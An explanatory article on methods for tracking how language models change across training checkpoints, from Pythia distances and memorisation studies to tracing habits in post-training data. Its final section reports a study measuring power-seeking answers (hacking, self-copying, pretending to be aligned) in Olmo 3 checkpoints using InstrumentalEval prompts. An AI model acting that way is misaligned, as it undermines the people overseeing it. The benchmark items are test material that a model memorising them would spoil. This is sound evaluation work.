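Averaging obscures the start of training most. With L = 6 and a checkpoint every 1,000 steps from step 0, the earliest comparison is between the average of steps 0 to 5,000 and the average of steps 6,000 to 11,000. Any change within the first 5,000 steps is hidden in the first average.

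### What the distances show in Pythia

Arnold and colleagues applied the method to Pythia checkpoints spaced 1,000 steps apart. They used 20 excerpts from OpenWebText and seven very short prompts, such as "I", "?" and an empty string. The paper gives times in "epochs", but these are training steps. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and Pythia's 143,000 steps amount to about one pass.

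With L = 6, the outputs changed most at the start of training. A second peak appeared near step 80,000 for both sets of prompts. The team measured changes in the weights in the same way and found a peak at about that step in the attention weights of layer 4. They suggest that the peaks in outputs and weights may be related.

This is weak evidence because the weights of different layers also changed quickly near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 50,000. If a match means falling within 5,000 steps of one of these four points, an output peak at a random step would have about a 28% chance of matching.

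With L = 1, the short prompts gave clear peaks near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. Each peak came from a single checkpoint whose outputs changed sharply, and the next checkpoint returned to roughly the earlier behaviour, so the peaks don't mark lasting transitions. The outlier near step 80,000 may also account for some or all of the broader peak there, since a large enough outlier can affect the curve even with L = 6. Recomputing the curve without that checkpoint would show how much of the peak depends on it.

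Individual prompts peaked at different times, so an average over prompts can hide a change that affects only some of them. Arnold and colleagues suggest automatically monitoring many prompts on different topics, without designing a score for each, which seems like the best use of the method. Researchers can then examine the checkpoints around a peak, starting with the texts that are much more probable on one side of it than on the other.

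### Later work with KL divergence

Researchers have since applied the same distances to harmful fine-tuning. For pretraining, two later studies of Pythia used another measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

In the yes-or-no example, the KL divergence is 1.65 bits from the earlier checkpoint to the later one and 1.97 bits in the other direction. KL divergence has no upper limit, and it grows quickly when one checkpoint gives very little probability to an output the other often produces.

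In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) estimated the KL divergence between checkpoints without generating any text. They computed each checkpoint's log-probabilities for the same 10,000 passages from the Pile, subtracted the averages for each passage and each model, and estimated the divergence from the squared distance between the resulting lists. They report it in bits per byte. The passages averaged 972 bytes, so 0.1 bits per byte is about 97 bits per passage.

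| Comparison | KL divergence (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, early (after warm-up) | 0.05 to 0.1 |
| Pythia checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| Final Pythia 410M models with different seeds | About 0.1 |
| Final Pythia models of different sizes | 0.15 to 1.7 |
| Popular models before and after 8-bit compression | 0.44 (median) |

In the last row, compressing a model to 8 bits per weight to save memory changed its outputs many times more than 1,000 steps of late training did. The compressed models weren't Pythia models, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Still, comparing a compressed copy of one checkpoint with a full-precision copy of another could show a large change that training didn't cause.

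After step 10,000, the divergence between neighbouring checkpoints stayed within a narrow range for every model size from 410 million to 6.9 billion weights. This makes a general transition near step 80,000 less likely at those sizes. However, an average over 10,000 passages could hide a change limited to certain prompts.

Kishino and colleagues also measured how the KL divergence between two checkpoints grows with the number of steps separating them. Between steps 120,000 and 130,000, the squared distance between the weights grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, as it would in a random walk. The KL divergence grew much more slowly, in proportion to the number of steps raised to a power between 0.15 and 0.33. With a power of 0.2, a tenfold increase in steps raises the divergence by only about 60%. Much of the difference between neighbouring checkpoints is probably fluctuation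 that later steps undo, so adding up these differences would greatly overstate how far the outputs moved overall.

Single-checkpoint outliers can also come from faulty weights. The team left out Pythia 1B's checkpoint at step 116,000 because its weights were anomalous. They also excluded the two outlier runs of the 410M model (seeds 3 and 4), whose loss spikes showed up in the KL divergence.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) looked for a transition in the words a model generated, but studied a single character-level model with 3.6 million weights.

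### Comparing seeds at the same step

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measures the average KL divergence between runs with different seeds at the same training step. It does this on 4,662 tokens from the Pile's validation set, with five seeds for each of five Pythia sizes from 14 to 410 million weights.

The divergence between runs went through four phases. Until about step 16, all the runs gave every token roughly the same probability, and the divergence barely changed. It then fell sharply until step 256, as the outputs came to match overall word frequencies. Between steps 256 and 2,000, the models began to use context, and the runs moved apart. After that, the larger models slowly converged, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had been at the start.

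The loss fell throughout, so the runs all got better at predicting text while becoming less alike. This is possible because two models that start out ignoring context can each improve by learning to use different parts of it.

A correlation between the models' log-probabilities would miss some of this. Fehlauer and colleagues point out that two untrained models have nearly uniform outputs, so they are close in KL divergence, but their tiny random deviations from uniform are uncorrelated. Conversely, two models can have almost perfectly correlated log-probabilities even if one is much more confident than the other.

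Runs agreed well on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "would", but on rare words they ended up further apart than before training. Averages over all words hide this difference too. A researcher who tests one seed on common words may overestimate how well the results carry over to rare ones.

The 410M results include seed 3, one of the two outlier runs, so the late divergence at that size may be higher than among normal runs. The sharp early changes also overlap with Pythia's learning-rate warm-up, which Fehlauer and colleagues list as a possible source of artefacts. However, the four phases appeared at about the same steps when the team compared the seeds on BLiMP's minimal pairs.

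### Comparing outputs with n-grams

The runs were most alike when their outputs matched word frequencies, which suggests that a checkpoint can also be described by finding a simple rule that predicts its outputs. Michaelov and colleagues did this for 1,418 model instances, each a particular model at a particular checkpoint. The instances came from the Pythia, Open-GPT2 and Parc models, which together cover three architectures (transformer, Mamba and RWKV).

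To avoid testing memorised sentences, the team built a dataset from FineWeb, a large web corpus, keeping only sentences that appear in neither the Pile nor OpenWebText. From each sentence they picked one word, in fifth position or later, that is a single token in every model's vocabulary. The main analysis used 77,999 words in context, with another 39,474 to check the fit.

For each word, they estimated n-gram probabilities for n from 1 to 5 by counting word sequences in the model's own training corpus. If "coffee with cream and" occurs 50 times in the corpus and "sugar" follows it 30 times, the 5-gram probability of "sugar" is 0.6. If the five-word phrase never occurs, the method drops the first word of the context and multiplies the shorter phrase's estimate by 0.4. The estimates don't add up to exactly 1 over all words, but with this much text they work about as well as more careful ones.

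At each checkpoint, the team correlated the model's log-probabilities with the n-gram log-probabilities. The correlation with word frequency (n = 1) peaked first, followed by n = 2, and so on up to n = 5. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, and it fell further in larger models. Chang, Tu and Bergen had already seen this order of peaks in small GPT-2 models. The team showed that it also holds for Mamba and RWKV, which process context very differently from a transformer.

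These correlations are hard to interpret separately because the predictors overlap. A common word tends to have a high 5-gram probability too. The team therefore fitted a regression with three predictors at each checkpoint:

$$\log P_{\text{model}} \approx \beta_1 \log P_{\text{1-gram}} + \beta_5 \log P_{\text{5-gram}} + \beta_s\, \text{similarity}$$

Similarity measures how close the word is in meaning to the words before it. The team computed it from fastText word vectors, which are lists of numbers arranged so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. They put all the variables on the same scale, so each coefficient shows how strongly the model's log-probabilities vary with one predictor when the other two stay the same. The coefficients went through three phases:

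| Phase | Word frequency | 5-gram probability | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rises sharply from about zero to its peak | Dips slightly below zero | Rises |
| 2 | Falls | Rises sharply | May dip briefly, then recovers |
| 3 | Levels off | Levels off | Levels off |

The regression fitted best when the coefficient for word frequency peaked. At that point, the three predictors explained 86% to 98% of the variance (R²) in the log-probabilities, depending on the model. The fit then worsened, but R² stayed at 0.5 or above for the rest of training, even in the largest models. It was below 0.5 only in the earliest steps, up to step 128 for the smallest Pythia model and step 32 for most others.

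Larger Pythia models generally went through the phases earlier, but the larger of the two Open-GPT2 models went through them later. Smaller models kept a larger coefficient for word frequency and a smaller one for 5-grams, perhaps because they have less capacity to learn longer patterns.

Even late in training, word frequency kept a positive coefficient after the regression accounted for 5-grams. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that models give common words more probability than the 5-grams justify. Part of the coefficient may instead make up for poor 5-gram estimates, since many five-word phrases are too rare to count reliably.

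### Why a good fit doesn't show that a model computes n-grams

An R² of 0.98 means that someone could predict most of the variation in a model's log-probabilities for these words without running the model, but it doesn't show how the model computes them.

The outputs of any good predictor of English will correlate with n-gram probabilities, because n-gram counts reflect how people write. A person who expects "sugar" after "coffee with cream and" will match the 5-gram count without having counted anything. A model that uses grammar and meaning would also match it, since the people who wrote the corpus used both.

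Two results from the same study support this caution. The fit hardly changed when the team used n-grams from OpenWebText to predict a model trained on the Pile, or the reverse. This suggests that the regression captures general regularities of written English, and that the model need not have stored the counts from its own corpus. Three different architectures also went through the same phases, so we can't infer any one mechanism from the phases. Other researchers have found circuits that compute bigrams in Pythia models, but they needed internal measurements to do so.

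The fit also averages over tens of thousands of words. An R² of 0.5 leaves half the variance unexplained, and that half probably contains much of what sets a capable model apart. The largest Pythia models had the worst fit late in training, when they were already outperforming smaller ones on standard benchmarks, so a falling R² can be a sign of progress. Listing the words the regression predicts worst at each checkpoint, and comparing the lists, would give a more specific idea of what the models were learning.

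Two predictors can also assign quite different probabilities even when their log-probabilities are highly correlated. If a model's log-probabilities are always exactly half those of the unigram predictor, the correlation is perfect, but the model gives a word with a frequency of 0.0001 a probability of 0.01. A distance such as KL divergence would show this difference.

### Testing models on artificial n-gram text

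In ordinary text, frequent phrases usually also make sense, so it's hard to tell whether a model relies on frequency or on meaning. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) separates the two by using artificial text. Its unigram text consists of tokens drawn at random according to their frequency in the Pile. In its bigram text, each token depends only on the one before it. Both match the Pile's simplest statistics and are otherwise as random as possible.

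The idea came from work on images. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) found in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* that image classifiers first use simple statistics, such as averages and correlations between pairs of values, and only later more complex ones.

Belrose and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia checkpoints on the artificial text. The loss fell to a low point between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,000 and then fell again. The low point came earlier for unigram text than for bigram text.

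The rise makes sense because the best strategy on unigram text is to predict token frequencies and ignore the context. A checkpoint that has started to use context will base its predictions on chance patterns in the random tokens and do worse. This is stronger evidence of context use than a correlation on ordinary text, because here using context makes predictions worse. It still doesn't show how a model computes its predictions.

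Belrose and colleagues explain the second fall by in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt without any change in the weights. A model with this ability can detect that the text is random and adjust its predictions, so its loss should be lower at later positions in a sequence. In Pythia 12B, the loss early in training was the same at every position. By step 1,000, it was lower at later positions in unigram sequences, but this happened in bigram sequences only after step 8,000. The timing fits the explanation well for unigram text but less well for bigram text, where the overall loss had started to fall long before step 8,000.

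In smaller models, the loss on artificial text rose again late in training. The team speculates that these models gradually forget simple statistics, while larger ones have enough capacity to retain them.

The team also trained small Pythia models with a much longer learning-rate warm-up, and this did not consistently change the overall shape of the curves. That makes it less likely that the early phases are a mere by-product of the warm-up, which was one of the worries about the comparison between seeds. The two studies agree fairly well on the timing:

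| Pythia steps | Different seeds (Fehlauer and colleagues) | Loss on unigram and bigram text (Belrose and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 256 | Become more alike | Falls to its low point |
| 256 to about 1,000 | Move apart | Rises |
| About 1,000 to 2,000 | Still moving apart | Begins to fall again |
| After 2,000 | Larger models slowly converge | Keeps falling in larger models |

All of this happens within the first 2% of the run. With L = 6 and a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, Arnold and colleagues' method would average together everything in the first three rows.

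### Tasks on which models get worse

On artificial text, a model can get worse at one kind of prediction while its overall loss improves, and the same can happen on tasks that people care about. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, tested the eight original sizes of Pythia on 12 multiple-choice tasks. They used eight checkpoints per model, at about 4 billion tokens, 8 billion, and so on up to 300 billion. Other researchers had already found that larger models do worse on these tasks, so Michaelov and Bergen tested whether more training would also make models worse.

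It did so clearly on five of the tasks:

- **Memo Trap** asks the model to end a famous quote with an unusual word. After an instruction to write a quote that ends in "heavy", followed by "Absence makes the heart grow", the right answer is "heavy" and the familiar one is "fonder".
- **Pattern Match Suppression** asks the model to break a repeated pattern, for example by ending a sequence of alternating letters unexpectedly.
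- **Hindsight Neglect** asks whether a bet was a good idea. In the examples given, good bets win and bad bets lose, but in the final question a good bet loses or a bad one wins.
- **TruthfulQA**, in two versions that count as separate tasks, tests whether the model prefers facts to popular misconceptions.

On these tasks, larger models did worse, longer training made models worse, and accuracy fell faster with training in larger models. Three more tasks showed signs of the same decline, but only in the largest one or two models. In one of them, Resisting Correction, the model has to repeat a sentence without fixing its mistakes. Models generally got better at this with size and training, but the 12-billion-parameter model suddenly got worse late in its training, a drop that results from the smaller models gave no reason to expect.

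These declines differ from the drop in grammar scores that Choshen and colleagues found on some minimal pairs, where models did worse because they stopped relying on a shortcut. On Memo Trap, the model probably does worse because it has learned the familiar phrase more thoroughly. Most readers would finish the quote with "fonder", so the 5-gram probability of that word is high, and more training on ordinary text makes the model more likely to choose it. A similar explanation is plausible for Pattern Match Suppression, where a model that has become better at continuing patterns has to break one. This explanation fits Hindsight Neglect less well because no familiar phrase points to the wrong answer, although the model may be copying a misleading regularity from the examples.

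The p-values in the study are probably too small, because the regression treats eight checkpoints from one run as independent observations. This hardly matters for the clearest cases, such as Memo Trap, where the effect of training was 11 times its standard error. The choice of tasks matters more, because larger models were already known to do badly on all 12, so the study can't show how common such declines are among ordinary tasks. Each model size also had only one seed. Pythia models were not trained to follow instructions, so the results may not apply to assistants.

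Michaelov and Bergen recommend that anyone who trains a model further repeat all the relevant tests, even if its overall performance has improved. Distances between checkpoints can help researchers decide where to test most closely, but they can't replace the tests because they don't distinguish a model that has learned to write "heavy" from one that has learned to write "fonder".

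## Attributing a change to the training data

More training on ordinary text probably taught Pythia to prefer "fonder" to "heavy" on Memo Trap, but comparing existing checkpoints can't confirm this. To show that particular data caused a change, researchers need to estimate how the model would have behaved without that data. They can compare texts the model has trained on with texts it hasn't, insert invented facts at steps of their choosing, or continue training from one checkpoint with and without the suspected data. Each method gives stronger evidence than the one before, because researchers control more of the training.

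### Why timing is weak evidence

Text that a model trained on while its score rose may have nothing to do with the rise, even if the text is relevant to the task. Suppose a Pythia model's score on mathematics problems rises between steps 50,000 and 51,000, and the training text for those steps includes thousands of worked solutions. Each Pythia batch holds 1,024 sequences, so 1,000 steps cover about a million. If 1% of the sequences in a well-shuffled corpus contain worked solutions, this stretch has about 10,240 such sequences, and other stretches of the same length typically differ from that by only about 100. The model therefore trained on about as many in the previous 1,000 steps, when its score didn't rise.

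The data mix changes much more between training stages than within them, but the learning rate usually changes between stages too. The model is also getting better at predicting text in general, so its score on almost any test may rise after training on almost any data. If code and worked solutions both become more common at the same step, the timing of a change in behaviour can't show which of them caused it.

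### Comparing seen and unseen texts

When developers publish the data order, researchers know which texts a checkpoint has already trained on. The simplest design compares these texts with unseen ones at the same checkpoint. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) does this for GPT-2 and Pythia, comparing each checkpoint's most recent training data with a validation set (text kept out of training). General improvement affects both groups, so it largely cancels out. But the comparison is fair only if the model would predict both groups equally well without having trained on either. This may not hold if, for example, the developers removed duplicates only from the training text.

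Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, avoid this problem with a method from econometrics called difference-in-differences, which compares gains instead of levels. They define memorisation as the effect of training on a text on the model's ability to predict that same text. Take some invented average log-probabilities for texts of 200 tokens, in nats (the unit of natural logarithms):

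| | Before training on the seen texts | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen texts | −510 | −502 | 8 |
| Unseen texts | −500 | −498 | 2 |

After training, the seen texts are still 4 nats less probable than the unseen ones, so the simple comparison would suggest that training on them did harm. But they gained 8 nats while the unseen texts gained 2, so the estimated effect of training on them is 6 nats. This makes a typical seen text about 400 times more probable than it would otherwise have been, or about 3% per token. In general, the estimate is

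$$\hat\tau_{g,c} = \left[\bar Y_c(g)-\bar Y_{g-1}(g)\right]-\left[\bar Y_c(\infty)-\bar Y_{g-1}(\infty)\right]$$

Here Ȳ<sub>c</sub>(g) is the average log-probability at checkpoint c of the texts that the model trained on at step g, and ∞ marks texts that it never trained on.

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that if the model had not trained on the seen texts, they would have gained as much as the unseen ones. If the seen texts were mostly code, and the model was improving quickly at code, they might have gained 5 nats even without that training. The true effect would then be 3 nats instead of 6. Random shuffling makes parallel trends plausible, and researchers can check whether the two groups moved together at checkpoints before step g.

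A further assumption is that a text has no effect on the model before the model trains on it. This is safe during the first pass through the data, but by the second pass the model has already trained on every text once. Lesci and colleagues used the Pythia models trained on the Pile without near-duplicates, and based their main analysis on checkpoints up to step 95,000, all from the first pass.

They sampled 100 training sequences from every 1,000 steps, 14,300 in all, plus 2,000 validation sequences, and computed the log-probability of each at 96 checkpoints. Because the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, they treated all the texts between two checkpoints as if the model had trained on them at the same moment. The first estimate after training therefore includes texts the model saw up to 1,000 steps earlier, so it probably understates the immediate effect.

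The immediate effect was larger early in training than late, and roughly followed the learning rate. It then faded, levelling off after about 25,000 steps. Larger models retained more, while the 70M model showed no lasting effect. At the end of the first pass, the models had memorised the most recent texts best, and for many earlier batches the effect was no longer statistically significant. Lesci and colleagues suggest that large updates early in training overwrite what the model has just learned, and that smaller updates later leave more of it intact. The effect of the most recent texts has also had the least time to fade, so the learning rate may not be the whole explanation.

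This design supports claims such as "training on these texts raised their log-probability by 6 nats on average in this run". It doesn't support claims about a single text, because individual texts also gain or lose probability for other reasons. It also can't show whether the training data caused a general habit, such as answering every question with code, because the same weights produce all of a model's replies, so there is no untouched group of replies to compare against.

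### Predicting which texts a model will memorise

In the earlier *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) measured memorisation without using unseen texts. They gave Pythia models the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised if the model reproduced the next 32 exactly. They wanted to know whether a developer could tell partway through a run which sequences the finished model would memorise.

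Pythia 12B was trained on 146 million sequences. After the first 23 million, it could reproduce only 50.0% of the sequences in that set that the finished model could reproduce. For the same set, this share, the recall, rose to 64.1% after 65 million sequences and 91.6% after 126 million, when 86% of the run was over. Precision, the share of a checkpoint's memorised sequences that the finished model had also memorised, was above 90% throughout. A developer can therefore expect the finished model to reproduce a sequence that an early checkpoint has memorised, but it may also reproduce many that the checkpoint hasn't.

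Smaller models did not solve the problem either. The fully trained 1.4B model, which took somewhat less compute than the first 23 million sequences of the 12B run, identified 55.4% of the sequences that the 12B model memorised.

Half of the sequences in the 12B comparison became reproducible only after the model had finished training on that part of the data. Perhaps copies or similar passages came up later, or the model got better at working out the continuation from the prompt. Testing for exact reproduction can't distinguish these explanations from a lasting effect of the original text. As Lesci and colleagues point out, the test assumes the model couldn't have produced the continuation without training on it. That assumption is reasonable for a long, unusual passage but not for a list of consecutive numbers.

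The two studies also disagree about whether a text's position in the training order matters. Biderman and colleagues relied on an earlier finding that it doesn't, and proposed putting sensitive text early in the run so that developers would get a warning sooner. Lesci and colleagues found that position matters, and attributed the disagreement to different measures and statistical methods. They also recommended putting sensitive text early, but their reason was that the model is then more likely to forget it.

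### Inserting invented facts

A real fact may appear in thousands of documents, so it is hard to tell which of them the model learned it from. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, avoided this problem by inventing facts. They had GPT-4 write 120 passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars, and prepared 15 test sentences for each passage. Five came directly from the passage, five were paraphrases, and five required the model to combine several statements. They then measured the log-probability of each test sentence's final phrase.

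They resumed training OLMo, a predecessor of OLMo 2, from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They restored the optimiser's state and continued with the original data, replacing a small part of certain batches with the invented passages. Some passages appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, either word for word or paraphrased each time. Others appeared only once.

The log-probability jumped after each insertion and then fell again. The peak came a few steps after the insertion, because the optimiser spreads the influence of each batch over several updates. The team therefore looked for the peak within 50 steps, by which time less than 1% of that influence remains. They measured forgetting by the share of the gain that the model still retained t steps after the last peak:

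$$R(t)=\frac{\ell_{\text{peak}+t}-\ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\text{peak}}-\ell_{\text{before}}}$$

If the log-probability of a phrase was −12 before the first insertion, −6 at the last peak and −9 some time later, the model has retained half of the gain.

The retained share fell roughly in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of t. Chang and colleagues call this a power law, although a straight line on such a plot is a logarithmic decline. The slope of the line is the decay constant, and a larger one means faster forgetting. For the model with 7 billion weights, the decay constants were:

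| Passages | Test sentences | 170 billion tokens | 500 billion | 1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated word for word | Copied from the passage | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Repeated word for word | Combining statements | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrased | Copied from the passage | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Paraphrased | Combining statements | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Repeating a passage word for word produced larger jumps than paraphrasing it, but the model usually forgot faster. By step 2,000, the remaining gains were similar. The jumps were larger in the 7B model than in the 1B model, but they didn't grow as pretraining went on.

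With word-for-word repetition, the latest checkpoint forgot most slowly because the learning rate was lower late in pretraining. When the researchers trained all three checkpoints at the same constant learning rate, the advantage disappeared. Without this control, the experiment would have wrongly suggested that models retain facts better as they mature, even though the researchers had chosen exactly what to insert and when.

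Chang and colleagues extend the fitted lines to the point where the gain reaches zero. They suggest that a model can't learn a fact that comes up at longer intervals than this, because it loses each gain before the next one. This would explain why models know little about obscure subjects. However, a falling straight line always reaches zero, whereas actual forgetting may level off first, as it did in the larger Pythia models. The studies used different models and measures, so they don't settle the matter, but the estimated limit seems less certain than the jumps.

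Inserting invented facts into the training data supports the claim that a particular passage, added at a known step, raised the probability of particular phrases by a measured amount. The model can't have learned the facts elsewhere, and a jump within 50 steps is too fast to come from general improvement. The slow decline afterwards is harder to interpret without a second run that continues from the same checkpoint but leaves out the passages. Chang and colleagues didn't test generated text, so their results don't show when the model would state an invented fact in an answer.

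### Branching from one checkpoint

To test whether certain data caused a wider change in behaviour, researchers can continue training from one checkpoint in two branches, one with the suspected data and one without. The second branch needs replacement text of the same length, since otherwise it would get less training. Everything else should stay the same, including the optimiser's state, the learning rate, the number of steps and the order of the remaining data.

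Suppose a model answers with unrequested code in 30% of replies after training with a suspected dataset and in 12% without it. The estimated effect of the dataset is 18 percentage points. To measure how much the results vary by chance, the researchers repeat both branches with different seeds. If branches with the same data differ by only two or three points, chance is unlikely to explain the 18-point gap.

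Researchers can attribute a difference in the branches' behaviour to the training data using outputs alone. The branches start from the same weights and differ systematically only in their data, so the data must be responsible for any difference that chance can't explain. Similarly, a clinical trial can show that a drug works without showing how. Researchers would need internal measurements to explain how the data changed the model's computations.

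The result can depend on where the branches begin. In their position paper, Biderman and colleagues distinguish between how a text affected one particular model and how it would affect the model if it were retrained on reshuffled data. The answers can differ because later data has more influence. Branches from a single checkpoint address the first question, while a claim about the training recipe in general requires several runs with the suspected data at different points.

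### Tracing habits to post-training data

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied unwanted habits in Tülu 3, whose training examples are public. They argue that a model can pick up accidental patterns within the many separate collections that developers combine for post-training. For example, Tülu 3 sometimes answered formally worded questions with code that nobody had asked for.

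TURF is a search tool for finding the likely source of an unwanted reply in the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data. A language model first describes ten features of every prompt and every reply in the data. Given an unwanted reply, TURF retrieves the 1,000 most similar reply features and counts which prompt features often accompany them. For the unrequested code, formal vocabulary in the prompt accompanied 831 of the 1,000. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses were in a single coding collection.

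This is still only a correlation. Some prompt feature will always have the highest count, even if the habit came from pretraining, so the search is most useful for deciding which data to test.

Murray and colleagues used retraining to find the source of one harmless habit in Tülu 3. The model often ended solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct", and over 100,000 training examples paired such problems with that phrase. When the researchers removed the phrase from the examples but kept the problems and solutions, the retrained model never used it on such problems. When they varied the numbers of examples with and without the phrase, the model also changed how often it used it. The habit therefore came from the phrase in the SFT data, not from the mathematics or pretraining.

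A more serious problem was that Tülu 3 sometimes denied true facts. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it answered that he hadn't. Coconot, a collection of about 11,000 prompts that teaches the model to challenge false assumptions, contains about 250 questions about when someone invented something. All of them have false premises, such as that James Watt invented the aeroplane. Murray and colleagues retrained the model with different numbers of these questions and of similar questions with true premises. Removing false-premise examples made the model deny true facts less often, as did adding true-premise ones. Every version still rejected more than 90% of false claims.

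Leaving out the coconot collection also lowered how often the model contradicted users in general. The effect of the 250 examples therefore depended on what else was in the data, and each collection may not account for a fixed share of the habit. An experiment that removes one collection measures its effect only in the presence of the others.

Adding LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, to mathematics problems at test time made Tülu 3 use a Python algebra library about 50% more often. The model had no access to the library, so it sometimes invented the results, and its accuracy fell. This shows that LaTeX triggers the behaviour. The experiment did not change the training data, so the claim that the behaviour came from a particular mathematics collection rests on a correlation.

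Murray and colleagues retrained only the SFT stage. The habits they followed through DPO and reinforcement learning generally survived, but grew stronger or weaker in ways the team couldn't predict. The retraining results therefore don't show how large each effect would be in the finished model.

### Varying pretraining before the same post-training

Researchers can also use branching to study how earlier training affects a later stage, by giving many checkpoints the same later training. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, did this with chess, where they could control all the data and check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on records of human games, fine-tuned them on lines of play followed by a solution, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if it got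 every move right. They removed every pretraining game that reached a position in the puzzle sets, so the models couldn't have memorised a test puzzle's answer from a game.

The main comparison covered models of four sizes after different amounts of pretraining, all trained with the same SFT and reinforcement-learning recipe. Models with a lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles on the first attempt after the same amount of reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between loss and score strengthened from −0.93 to −0.99 as the amount of reinforcement learning increased. Models pretrained on more tokens also tended to improve faster during reinforcement learning.

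Shen and colleagues controlled the amount of pretraining, so at a given model size they can attribute higher final scores to more pretraining. The loss predicts the final score very well in this setting, with a correlation of −0.99. But they didn't vary the loss independently, so the correlation doesn't show that any change that lowers the loss would also improve the final score.

They repeated the test with a language model of 1 billion weights, trained mostly on mathematical text. They took 14 checkpoints from between 10 and 200 billion tokens and trained each on a further 5 billion tokens while lowering the learning rate, the remedy described earlier for comparing unfinished checkpoints. They then gave each copy the same post-training. Longer pretraining again led to higher scores after reinforcement learning, and to faster improvement.

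The team also used the chess models to study what reinforcement learning changed. They estimated the probability of each legal move before and after this stage, averaging over 128 sampled lines of reasoning per puzzle. On easy puzzles, the training mostly raised the probability of correct moves the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% into the model's top three, but it also raised the probability of wrong moves the model already favoured. This may be why success on a single attempt improved much more consistently than success in at least one of 16 attempts.

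Each chess puzzle has one designated solution, and the models' vocabulary had only 81 tokens, so the exact figures won't apply to ordinary language. The before-and-after comparison also measures the effect of the whole reinforcement-learning stage. Researchers could separate the effect of the rewards from that of more practice on puzzles by training a second copy of the same fine-tuned model on the correct solutions to the same puzzles.

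## Following behaviour through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Ai2 published intermediate checkpoints from Olmo 3's RLVR stage, and Alparslan and colleagues used them to track how often the model gave power-seeking answers from SFT to the final release. They report enough detail for readers to redo most of the statistics.

### Power-seeking answers at sixteen checkpoints

An agent with almost any goal can pursue it better if it stays in operation, gains resources and avoids interference. This idea, called instrumental convergence, raises the worry that reinforcement learning, which trains a model to achieve something, might also teach it to seek power. The team's 76 prompts come from InstrumentalEval, a benchmark covering six behaviours, including hacking, self-copying and pretending to be aligned. In one prompt, the model is organising a climate conference that influential sceptics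 plan to attend, and the user asks about steps that "humans may not immediately notice". Prompts like this come close to requesting manipulation, so a high rate of such behaviour may show that the model readily follows suggestions more than that it has goals of its own.

The team ran each prompt once on each of 16 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B Think, using greedy decoding. GPT-4o, the judge model, scored every answer from 0 to 1, and the team flagged answers that scored at least 0.5. The table shows nine of the checkpoints. The last column gives the results of McNemar's exact test on the team's counts of changed items.

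| Checkpoint | Flagged (95% interval) | Newly flagged since SFT | No longer flagged | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 25.0% (16–36) | | | |
| DPO | 38.2% (28–49) | 18 | 8 | 0.08 |
| RLVR step 175 | 34.2% (24–45) | 15 | 8 | 0.21 |
| RLVR step 200 | 46.1% (34–58) | 22 | 6 | 0.004 |
| RLVR step 275 | 38.2% (28–49) | 17 | 7 | 0.06 |
| RLVR step 450 | 35.5% (25–46) | 15 | 7 | 0.13 |
| RLVR step 800 | 22.4% (13–32) | 10 | 12 | 0.83 |
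| RLVR step 1,375 | 17.1% (9–25) | 6 | 12 | 0.24 |
| RLVR final | 11.8% (5–20) | 3 | 13 | 0.02 |

Most of the rise in the rate came during DPO, before RLVR began. Nine of the ten checkpoints from the end of DPO to step 450 had rates between 34.2% and 40.8%, and the exception was step 200. Alparslan and colleagues describe a rise during DPO and early RLVR, a peak near step 200 and then a decline. But the rate was back to its level at the end of DPO by step 275, so the peak looks like a fluctuation at a single checkpoint. The lasting change during RLVR is the decline after step 450.

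A Bonferroni correction for the 15 checkpoints compared with SFT raises the p-value for step 200 to about 0.06. Most people would have chosen in advance to compare SFT with the final model, so that comparison's p-value of 0.02 is easier to accept without correction.

Neither comparison isolates RLVR, which started from the DPO checkpoint. GPT-4o flagged 29 answers after DPO and 9 in the final model. The paper doesn't list which items changed between the two, but even in the least favourable case, where none of the 9 was among the 29, the p-value is about 0.002. The decline during RLVR is therefore better supported than either the peak or the drop from SFT.

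Many items changed, some in each direction. Between SFT and step 800, for example, 22 of the 76 items changed, although the total fell by only two. Each checkpoint answered each prompt only once, so it is impossible to tell how many of these changes would recur if the same checkpoints were tested again.

The team also fitted a line with a break at step 200. They apparently chose that step because the rate peaked there, so the fit is weak evidence of a turning point. They found that the slope after the break differs significantly from zero and concluded that it also differs from the earlier slope, but that conclusion would need a direct comparison of the two slopes.

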